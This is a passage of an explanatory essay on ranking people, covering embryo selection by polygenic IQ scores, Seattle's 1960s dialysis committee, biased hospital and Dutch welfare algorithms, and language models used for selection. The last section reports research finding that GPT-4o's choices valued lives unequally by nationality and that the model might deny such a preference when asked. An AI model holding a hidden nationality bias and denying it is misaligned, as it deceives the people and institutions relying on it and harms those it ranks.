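Of the four best-known companies, Genomic Prediction (the oldest) and Orchid have concentrated on disease, while Herasight and Nucleus also rank embryos by IQ. Heliospect Genomics charged $50,000 to test 100 embryos and claimed it could raise IQ by six points, as Basile reported in *Increase a baby’s IQ 6+ points by… testing the embryo?* (2024).

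Herasight estimates a gain of about six points from five embryos, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The formula gives 5.6 points with the company's own corrected figure of 0.46, slightly less than its estimate, and 4.4 points with the uncorrected 0.36. Both results assume that the first transfer leads to a birth.

Herasight has given outsiders more to examine than companies in this business usually do, but not enough to reproduce its improvement on earlier scores. Its score explained 16 percent of the differences in the UK Biobank test, while earlier scores had explained at most 10 percent. The company kept the details of its algorithm secret for commercial reasons. The journal that published the results accepted this, although one of the three reviewers recommended rejecting the paper unless it included the details. Other researchers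 can still check the methods, which Herasight also applied to a weaker score built from public data.

In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported that the company projected a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos. The figure comes from a technical document that Nucleus published in September, and it is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos. Parents who did without the ranking would not deliberately pick the lowest, so an average embryo is a better comparison. By Nucleus's own method, the top embryo's expected advantage over an average one is about 7.2 points.

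The arithmetic behind the claim is correct. Nucleus says that its model explains about 19 percent of the variation in cognitive ability within families, which corresponds to an r of 0.44. With that value, the formula gives a gain of 7.1 IQ points for the best of ten embryos. If half of all transfers fail, the gain falls to about 5 points. These figures rest on data from about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, and no one has yet measured the IQs of children chosen this way.

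Nucleus advertised on the New York subway and used the slogan "Have your best baby". On September 11, 2026, the National Advertising Division, an American industry watchdog, recommended that it change or drop several claims. The watchdog found that the evidence did not show Nucleus could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. It also objected to claims about height, eye color and disease risk, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal. Choosing embryos by score can raise their average IQ even if the score is a poor guide to which embryo would have the highest IQ, so the company's model and the watchdog's objection could both be sound.

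### Disease risk

The case for ranking embryos by disease risk is stronger than the case for ranking them by IQ, though it depends on how parents use the scores. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) modeled two approaches in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*. Parents who only rule out embryos at very high risk reduce their child's risk only slightly, because most couples have no such embryo. Parents who always choose the embryo with the lowest risk reduce it much more. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the reduction in relative risk at under 10 percent for the first approach and close to 50 percent for the second with some current scores.

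A large relative reduction can be small in absolute terms. About 1 percent of people develop schizophrenia, so if selection halved that risk, 200 couples would have to use it to prevent one case. For a couple with a strong family history, the benefit could be much larger. A more pessimistic commentary on the same research, *What's the use?* (Fletcher, Wu and Lu, 2021), argues that selecting embryos against traits that depend on many genes has few benefits.

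Scores for disease are also improving. *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks* presents 17 of them. The best, for type 2 diabetes, accounts for up to 21 percent of the variation in underlying risk. The paper also notes that researchers have tested very few disease scores within families.

### The professional bodies and the public

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), which represents fertility doctors, concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use. ASRM's announcement says the tests should be used only in research supervised by an ethics board. The full opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), says doctors should not use the test to select nonmedical traits. It does not discuss such selection further, describing it as outside the scope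 of reproductive medicine.

The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) also opposes the tests for now. In *Polygenic Risk Score Testing Embryo Selection*, it noted that few studies supported the companies' claims of better outcomes. It has since repeated that the test is "not yet appropriate for clinical use", as quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *ACMG*.

These opinions do not bind the companies. Most of the objections concern evidence, so the college, which qualified its opinion with "yet", could change its mind if a trial or a long follow-up answered them. Because ASRM refused to discuss IQ, parents considering ranking embryos by IQ have little advice except from the people selling the ranking.

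Americans approve of embryo screening more than their doctors do, at least when it is for disease. In *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, a 2024 survey of about 1,400 adults, roughly three-quarters approved of screening for physical or psychiatric illnesses, but only about a third approved of it for behavioral or physical traits. Many also worried about false expectations and eugenics.

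People's answers change when the question is about their own child. In *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to imagine a free and safe service that raised a child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3 to 5 percent. About 38 percent said they would probably use it, compared with 68 percent for a test preparation course. Respondents were more willing to use the service if the researchers told them that most people in their position would use it.

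### Whether parents should choose

The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in *Procreative Beneficence* (2001) that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one expected to have the best life. He meant this as moral advice and opposed forcing anyone to follow it.

His argument assumes that intelligence and other traits besides health make a life go better. Herasight's data partly support this. The sibling with the higher score tended to have somewhat more education, a higher income, better self-reported health and more satisfying friendships, but was not detectably happier or more satisfied with work. The study may have been too small to detect a modest difference in either.

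Savulescu also assumes that parents have useful information about which embryo has the better prospects. They do for sickle cell anemia, but the information about IQ is weak. A defender can reply that a couple with five embryos has to pick one anyway, and a weak clue is better than none. This is a good reply for couples who already need IVF, but it is much less persuasive for fertile couples, because the woman would have to take hormones and have her eggs surgically removed for an average gain of perhaps 3 IQ points. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a 2024 review of the debate, weighs the benefits and harms separately for different groups of patients.

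One of Savulescu's premises is that parents can have a duty to choose one embryo even though the choice makes no child better off. A different embryo would have become a different person, so the child who is born cannot complain of having missed a higher IQ. Yet most people think a woman has a reason to wait three months to conceive if waiting would avoid a serious disability in her child, even though she would then have a different child. This supports Savulescu's premise for serious harms, but it is less clear that the same reason extends to a few IQ points, or that it outweighs a couple's wish to accept whatever child they get.

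Nicholas Agar's *Liberal Eugenics* (2004) makes the weaker claim that parents may choose, within limits. Agar thinks the main wrong of the old eugenics was that states imposed a single ideal on everyone. Parents already shape their children through schools and music lessons, and he sees no deep moral difference between shaping a child through environment and through genes. He would forbid choices that narrow a child's freedom to pursue a different life from the one the parents had in mind.

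The history partly supports Agar, since force did the worst damage in the United States, Germany and Japan. But officials who relied on rewards, as in Singapore, could still be wrong about heredity and insult the people they hoped would have fewer children. Schooling also differs from selection in that a parent teaches a child who already exists, a difference that matters to critics.

Disability scholars such as Adrienne Asch based their objection on that difference. Asch argued that when parents reject an embryo because of one predicted trait, they let the trait stand for the whole person, and that the practice as a whole conveys to disabled people that it would have been better if others like them were not born. Defenders answer that wanting to spare a child an illness implies no contempt for people who have it, as when a pregnant woman takes folic acid. Asch's side can reply that folic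 acid protects a future child, whereas selection replaces that child with another. The objection does not show that every choice is wrong, and parents who avoid a fatal childhood disease can have many motives. It has more force against screening for autism and ADHD, which Nucleus offers according to Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies*, because many people with these conditions do not regard them as illnesses to be prevented.

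The sociologist Troy Duster warned in *Backdoor to Eugenics* (1990) that eugenics could return without any state program, through screening and treatment that individuals choose for themselves. His warning assumes that private choices have a collective effect, and that prejudice and commercial offers shape them. The second assumption looks sound, since parents choose from a company's list and Meyer's respondents were influenced by what they believed other people were doing. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) argues that startups like Herasight pressure parents to help their children compete from the beginning of life. If children are competing for places at selective colleges, one child's gain is another's loss, and parents may feel obliged to buy the test to keep up.

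Selecting embryos for IQ would currently have a negligible genetic effect on the population. About one American baby in 40 is born through IVF. If the parents of all these babies selected for IQ and each baby gained 2.8 points, the average for all American babies would rise by less than a tenth of a point. For now, the evidence supports Duster's warning better as a prediction about what parents and society will come to expect than as a prediction about the gene pool.

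Price is a more immediate worry. Nucleus launched its service at $5,999, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, and later charged $8,999 for up to 20 embryos, on top of the cost of IVF. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) describes a potential genetic advantage that some families are already buying and others cannot afford. Savulescu accepted that selection might increase inequality. A government could subsidize embryo selection, but officials would then have to decide which traits deserved public money, and the state would again be setting the criterion. A subsidy would also benefit some families less, because the scores are less accurate for people of their ancestry.

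### From sickle cell anemia to IQ

Developers of a genetic score for IQ have more freedom to decide what they are measuring than developers of a single-gene test, which detects the cause of a particular disease. Herasight trained its score mainly on UK Biobank's 13-question test of verbal and numerical reasoning, because many volunteers had taken it and genes predicted the results fairly well. For each of 11 mental tasks, it also tried several ways of scoring the answers and kept the one with the strongest genetic signal. This is a reasonable way to build a strong predictor, but it means that what counted as intelligence depended partly on how easily it could be predicted from genes. The results from the American children, who took different tests, give some reassurance that the score measures something broader.

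Leading geneticists endorsed eugenics in the 1910s, but the main professional bodies now oppose the sale of these tests. The companies rely on other sources of respectability, including published validation studies, well-known investors such as Peter Thiel's Founders Fund and, above all, their customers' freedom to choose. Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, denies that its service is eugenics and says that "best" refers to reducing disease risk. Coast FM quotes the psychologist Eric Turkheimer, who calls such firms "new eugenics companies".

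Companies expanded embryo scoring in small steps. Genomic Prediction moved from testing chromosomes and single genes to scoring embryos for common diseases. In 2018 it also offered to warn parents about embryos with a high risk of intellectual disability, a service it later withdrew. By 2024 Heliospect was selling predictions of IQ across the normal range, and in 2025 Nucleus advertised a list of traits that included baldness and left-handedness. Nucleus now screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and offers predictions of height, body mass, hair color and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026).

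At each step the predictions became less certain and the number of potential customers grew, since few couples carry the sickle cell mutation but any couple might want a clever child. Each step also took little extra work, because once a laboratory has read embryos' genomes to look for a serious disease, a company needs only another list of weights to rank the same embryos by predicted IQ.

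## Deciding who gets medical care and welfare

Hospitals and welfare offices provide things that people can hardly do without, so a bad selection criterion does more harm there than in most places. In 1962, a patient with kidney failure who could not get dialysis usually died within weeks, whereas a couple who go without an embryo ranking give up a few expected IQ points at most. Ranking people also treats the supply of care and aid as fixed, although hospitals and governments decide how much to provide.

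### Seattle's committee

In 1960 Belding Scribner, a professor of medicine at the University of Washington, thought of a U-shaped plastic tube that stayed in a patient's arm so that nurses could connect the patient to an artificial kidney repeatedly. The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in 1962 with three beds. It could treat up to 12 patients, but 60 needed treatment, according to University of Washington Magazine's *A stroke of genius saved countless lives with dialysis*.

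Doctors first ruled out the candidates they considered medically or psychiatrically unsuitable. Seven people appointed by the county medical society then chose among the rest: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labor leader and a surgeon. They served anonymously and without pay. Sanford notes in *What Scribner Wrought* that people came to call them the "God Committee".

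The doctors told the committee members that there were no guidelines, so the members invented their own, as Shana Alexander (1962) describes in the Life magazine article that made the committee famous. On the doctors' advice, the members rejected everyone over 45 and all children. They then limited the program to residents of Washington State, whose taxes had helped to pay for the research. This rule excluded their first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighboring state. For everyone else, they would weigh age, sex, marital status, number of dependents, income, net worth, education, occupation and emotional stability.

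Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The committee had to choose two of five candidates. A housewife from Walla Walla would have had to move her family to Seattle, which her husband couldn't afford. A chemist and an accountant had the best education, which the housewife on the committee connected with their potential service to society. The surgeon took a small businessman's active church work as a sign of "character and moral strength". An aircraft worker had six children, and the labor leader argued that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a young widow with six. The committee chose the aircraft worker and the businessman, and both were alive and well when the article appeared.

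Some of these considerations were plausibly relevant to the treatment. Patients had to keep to a strict diet, look after a permanent open wound and spend two nights a week on the machine, and the labor leader feared that someone who gave up would waste a place. He took religion and a large family as evidence of willpower, but nobody had tested whether churchgoers kept to the diet any better. Other considerations concerned a person's value to everyone else, and these could conflict. Savings might show prudence, but they also meant that the patient's family could manage without him. Alexander concluded that a candidate had the best chance if he had many children and no money, and fell ill when few others were dying of the same disease.

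The committee members never met the candidates. They read a case history written by each patient's own doctor, and some doctors wrote better than others. The state official admitted that the committee had made life-or-death decisions "on a virtually intuitive basis".

In 1968 the psychiatrist David Sanders and the law professor Jesse Dukeminier attacked the committee in the UCLA Law Review. They argued that its members had judged candidates by their own middle-class values, such as churchgoing and volunteer work, which counted against creative people who did not conform. They wrote that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". The first five patients were a car salesman, a physicist, an engineer, an aircraft worker and an oil company employee, which fits the charge, though five patients are too few to prove it. The committee's lawyer had also told Alexander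 that he was not sure a great painting or symphony would weigh more with him than the needs of a woman with six children. The difficulty is that seven strangers were using this preference, which many people would share, to decide who lived.

### Paying for more machines

The lawyer once asked his colleagues what they would do if a rich man offered to finance the whole program in return for a place for his own candidate. He thought one act of favoritism might save many other people, but the rest of the committee would not agree. The banker said Congress could pay for everyone, though he wondered where such spending would stop.

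His worry was reasonable. Alexander reported that kidney disease killed about 100,000 Americans a year, that about one in 50 of them was suitable for dialysis, and that treatment cost $15,000 a year per patient. That means 2,000 new patients each year, costing $30 million in the first year. But dialysis is for life, so if all of them survived, there would be 20,000 patients after ten years, costing $300 million a year.

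The Seattle committee dissolved in 1967, because home dialysis had freed enough beds. Five years later, a last-minute Senate amendment to a Social Security bill extended Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, to nearly all patients with kidney failure. American hospitals no longer had to choose dialysis patients by their worth to society. The banker was right about the expense. Medicare now spends tens of billions of dollars a year on kidney failure, partly because doctors stopped turning away older and sicker people. Funding has not ended the shortage of kidneys for transplant, which depend on donors, and patients still wait years for one.

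### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals run care-management programs, which give people with complex illnesses a dedicated nurse, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. These programs are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product through the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

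The software takes in a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race. It uses these to predict what each patient will cost the following year, and the hospital treats the prediction as a measure of need. Patients in the top 3 percent qualify automatically for the program. The hospital asks the doctors of other patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

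Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including trouble with transport or time off work, distrust of doctors, and doctors' own prejudice. Of two equally sick patients, one might see specialists regularly and cost $12,000 next year, while the other struggles to get to appointments and costs $10,200. A model that predicts both costs perfectly would rank the first patient higher. If the cutoff for extra help from a nurse falls between them, the patient who was already getting less care won't get that help.

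At the cutoff for automatic enrollment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, although Black and white patients with the same score had about the same medical costs.

Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those above the automatic cutoff. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share to 46.5 percent. The simulation measures the gap, but a better proxy alone would not raise the share that far, because the swaps relied on each patient's race and actual illnesses, which the software does not have.

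For a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's own data. The models differed only in what they predicted.

| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
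| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. Those patients would have accounted for somewhat less of the hospital's spending, which matters because the program is partly meant to save money. Predicting cost therefore made some sense, and it was convenient because insurers already record costs. None of the three models predicts who would benefit most from having a nurse, which is what a hospital wants to know.

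Doctors had the final say over most enrollments, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. If the hospital had filled the same number of places by predicted illness, the share would have been 29.2 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a score that combined predicted illness with predicted cost. In a test on existing records, the new score reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients who had the same score, by 84 percent. They planned to put an improved version into a later release. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* quotes Obermeyer's hope that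 developers would audit such products before using them on patients.

A better score moves places from some patients to others without adding any. In the simulation, about 29 of every 100 automatic places moved from white patients to sicker Black patients. This is an improvement, but many of the people who lost their places were presumably ill too, and only a larger program could have helped both groups.

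### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who work or study can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs, from a third for high-income families to 96 percent for low-income families. The tax authority pays in advance and calculates the exact amount afterwards, so honest families can easily end up having to repay some of the money.

From 2013 the authority used a "risk classification model" to decide which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked. Developers compared past applications that the authority had classed as correct with ones it had classed as incorrect. The model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors and added them up. The authority automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to an official, who could not see why they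 had scored high.

One of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The government denied that this made nationality a risk factor, but it seems to have been one, because citizenship affected people's scores. Staff also searched by nationality without the model. After an alert concerning 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

The score was supposed to estimate the risk that an application was inaccurate, not that it was fraudulent. A high score stopped a family's payments at once. Officials asked for more evidence, often without telling parents what was missing, and could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. If the parents had forgotten a signature or paid their own share of the fees late, the authority could make them repay everything.

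Suppose a poor family's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers €11,520 and the parents owe €480. If they paid €80 less than they owed, the authority could reclaim the full €11,520. A rich family with the same costs and the same shortfall would have to repay about €4,000. If someone the authority had labeled a fraudster owed it more than €3,000, it also assumed they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them pay in installments. Both families would owe more than €3,000, but only the rich one would be likely to have the money.

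The authority had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs. This gave its officials the same incentive that sterilization targets gave officials in Japan.

Accounts differ on how much the software was to blame. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives an algorithm "a leading role" in the scandal, while Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" part of it. Amnesty is probably closer, because wrongful demands for repayment had begun years before 2013, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The model helped determine whom officials checked, and its use of citizenship directed more of those checks at foreigners. But the repayment rule ruined people. If the authority had asked the poor family for only €80, being flagged would have caused them a few difficult months, not ruin.

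In December 2020 a parliamentary committee reported an unprecedented injustice, and in January 2021 the entire cabinet resigned. The data protection regulator had found in 2020 that the tax authority was unlawfully processing the second nationality of Dutch citizens. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that the authority still held this data on more than 1.4 million people in 2018, four years after it should have deleted it. In November 2021 the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021).

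More than 69,000 parents applied for compensation, and the government had assessed all of them by the end of 2025, according to a letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), its upper house, put the total paid at over €1.7 billion and the average at about €40,400 for each recognized victim, which implies roughly 42,000 victims. The state had for years demanded every signature from parents, but it then chose to pay each recognized victim at least €30,000, knowing that some had lost less. About 60 percent received that minimum.

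### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam's welfare office began to design its own model, Smart Check, in 2019, the year the national scandal over risk profiles broke. Caseworkers were choosing which welfare applicants to investigate. Investigators could demand bank records or visit a home unannounced, and in more than half of investigations they found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a higher proportion of cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, drawing on the city's documents and interviews with the people involved.

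The city took almost every precaution that specialists recommend. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and limited it to 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. It left out gender, age, nationality and postal code. It sought advice from its data protection officer, academics and the consulting firm Deloitte, and described the model in the public Algorithm Register. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, explains that three employees in turn would handle a flagged application before the city decided on it.

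Officials also consulted the Participation Council, whose 15 members included welfare recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded them to drop some variables, but in March 2022 it asked the city to abandon the experiment. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

The training data were a weak point because they reflected investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned to predict what investigators had judged suspicious. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice.

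The city also had to decide what counted as fair. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Chance that someone with nothing to investigate is flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Chance that a flag is wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

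The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The same figures imply that investigators had judged about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 percent of the Dutch ones to be worth investigating. As long as those rates differ, no model that wrongly flags anyone can treat the two groups equally on all four measures. The rates may also reflect bias among the investigators. The city decided to equalize the second measure, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. This was a sensible but political choice, and the city council heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

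In a trial on recent applications that had no consequences for the applicants, the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The city also tested its caseworkers, which is unusual. They were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to cases in which a non-Western applicant's file had deserved investigation, and more to similar cases with Western applicants. The gap between the two groups nearly disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants, which nobody had tried to correct, got wider.

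The city then ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It was also 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The model flagged too many people because it was trained mostly on suspicious cases, and a higher cutoff would have helped. The reversal is harder to explain, though for women it could partly be chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about one person in ten, a gap of 22 percent would arise by chance about one time in six.

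In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to improve it. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Groot Wassink's decision looks right even apart from the bias, since the model led to more people being investigated for almost no gain. But the city went back to its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use and still describes it as fairer and more accurate than the staff.

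In May 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination urged the government to suspend data-driven fraud profiling until safeguards were in place, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). The commission acknowledged that a suspension would significantly affect government agencies.

### Where the shortage comes from

Anyone who meets the conditions for a welfare benefit is entitled to it, so applicants do not compete with each other as dialysis patients did when there were too few machines. Investigators' time and the public's patience with overpayments are scarce, but a government can ease the pressure on both by changing the rules. Officials would have fewer mistakes to look for if a childcare benefit required fewer documents or did not have to be recalculated afterwards.

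Increasing budgets takes time, however, and leaves less money for other uses. The patients of 1962 could not wait ten years for Congress, so someone had to choose among them, and choosing carefully was worth the effort. The committee also made the shortage hard to ignore, because a national magazine reported that seven citizens were deciding who would die. By contrast, a patient whose score falls just short of the 97th percentile may never learn that the program exists.

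Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Such a model would also make mistakes, and the city would have to budget for the extra claims. But anyone it wrongly selected would get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

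## Language models that choose between people

A general-purpose language model can rank welfare applicants, tenants or patients as soon as someone describes the task in a paragraph, without anyone first designing a test or collecting past cases. Amsterdam's welfare office, by contrast, spent several years building a model for a single task. Some employers already use language models to score résumés, and British asylum officials read summaries of interviews that such models produce.

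### A test that anyone can write

Henry Goddard's staff took two and a half months to test 191 immigrants on Ellis Island. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five language models for one academic paper, *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. At that scale, an institution has little financial reason to limit whom it assesses.

A language model can also work out facts that a person never stated. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a casual post about traffic near the "Industrial Area" roundabout, a crowded mall and the price of karak, a spiced tea. The writer also remembers watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. A model, like a reader who knows the region, can infer from these clues that the writer lives in Doha and is about 28 to 33 years old. The age is less certain than that range suggests, because someone who was seven in 2010 could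 also have watched the Games after school and would now be 23.

Researchers have long profiled people from their writing, but *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that language models have made this more accurate and easier to do on a large scale. *GraphProfiler* (2026) uses one prompt to infer age, education, income, home, birthplace and sex, with a blank where the user enters the trait. The prompt includes instructions to answer "Unknown" if the text does not support an inference and not to guess from stereotypes, but anyone who wanted guesses could delete those instructions.

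The accuracy of such inferences varies by trait. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tested how well Google's Gemini could infer people's traits from the advertisements they had seen online. Gemini put 41 percent of them in the right age bracket, about twice as many as always guessing the most common bracket would have. Models also beat human annotators on education and employment, but models and annotators both did poorly on income. If an agency removes birthplace from its application form but has a model read applicants' personal statements, birthplace may therefore still affect its decisions.

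An office that uses a language model to choose between people can change its criterion by rewriting a sentence of the model's instructions, and the people it assesses may never find out. By contrast, Utah's legislature had to amend a statute in 1961 to change the ground for sterilization from heredity to fitness as a parent.

Whoever writes the prompt can also change the results without meaning to. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had five models judge pairs of cover letters written to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They told the models to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, which should make no difference to the quality of a letter. The role significantly changed the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions. Asking for an explanation before the rating also changed the results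 on three of the six.

A model can produce a reason for any choice it makes, even when there is hardly a good one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* presents models with pairs of prominent people, asks "Who do you care about more?" and requires a brief reason before each pick. The German court that ordered August Alzen's sterilization also gave written reasons, including one for dismissing his employer's praise, but the judges had to read his file to write them. When software writes the reasons, they no longer show that anyone has considered the case.

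### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the choices of 23 language models fit a consistent scale of value. They described two states of the world, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders because models sometimes favor the first option.

The researchers then assigned each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favors it. Because a model's answers vary, each utility is a bell curve with an average μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is:

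- P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or 84 percent. The researchers adjusted the averages and variances until the formula matched the model's choices as closely as possible. The formula fit larger models' choices better, and those choices were also more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, with the model choosing x over y, y over z, and z over x.

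To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

- utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

The researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life roughly as much as ten American lives. The utilities would have this ratio if a were 1 for both countries and b were 2.3 higher for Japan, since ln(10) is about 2.3. The model also valued Chinese lives above American ones, and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones. The researchers noted that the model might deny any such preference if asked directly.

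An exchange rate can look more extreme than the choices behind it. If the number of people barely affects the model's choices, so that a is only 0.25, a difference of 0.58 in b produces the same rate of ten to one. With both variances at 0.5, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life 72 percent of the time. If a were 1 and the exchange rate were still ten to one, it would do so 99 percent of the time.

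### What a change of wording does

Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o, but let it answer "No preference". The model gave that answer for every pair of the 11 countries. When they removed the option, its choices again produced a ranking of nationalities.

Critics have also objected that the original question described the two options as "observations about the state of the world". News that people in a poor country have survived a deadly disease might imply that the country's hospitals have improved, so a model could prefer that news without valuing those people more highly.

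These are good reasons to doubt that GPT-4o consistently treats one Japanese life as worth ten American ones. They are less reassuring about selection, because an institution with two candidates and one place has to choose. If it uses a model to decide between otherwise equal candidates, even a slight bias toward one nationality will repeatedly favor that group.

Similar preferences appear in models from 2026. Zhou and Ackerman tested seven, including GPT-5.4 mini, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). When the models chose between saving lives in different countries, utilities fitted to some of their choices correctly predicted about 93 percent of the rest.

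Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether these preferences affected the models' work. They asked for essays, translations and other texts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. A panel of other models preferred texts written for an outcome the model had ranked high over those written for a low-ranked one only 51 percent of the time. Texts written under a plain instruction to make a strong effort won 77 percent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman concluded that such preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. The results offer some reassurance to people who fear that models will pursue goals of their own, but when a model is used for selection, its preferences could affect the choice itself without changing how much effort it makes.

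Trhlik and colleagues had models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate between them across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. The amount of money that a model's choices equated with a human life could nearly double from one task to another.

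Rankings of lives in different world regions were among the least stable, though stability also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models to the task overall, but it ranked these lives in almost the same order every time. As with the résumé audits, a test of one model on one task is therefore poor evidence about another model or task.

The Center for AI Safety's dashboard covers newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, but its questions are about which country they trust more and whose growing influence they would welcome. It does not test how many lives they would trade, so its rankings cannot show whether the old exchange rates persist.

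### When every employer uses the same model

A popular language model can turn people away from hundreds of companies, far more than a prejudiced recruiter could. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, models firms that take turns hiring the best candidate left, using either a shared ranking or a less accurate one of their own. The shared ranking can be better for any single firm and still lead to worse hiring overall if they all use it, because a separate ranking, even a less accurate one, sometimes corrects the shared one's mistakes.

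Applicants can be much more likely to be rejected by every employer when employers use the same model. Suppose that the same people apply to ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers decide independently, 1 applicant in 1,024 is rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model and the same cutoff, 1 in 2 is. If they use different models that partly agree, the share is somewhere in between. When applicants' scores follow a bell curve and any two employers' scores have a correlation of 0.5, 1 applicant in 11 is rejected by all ten.

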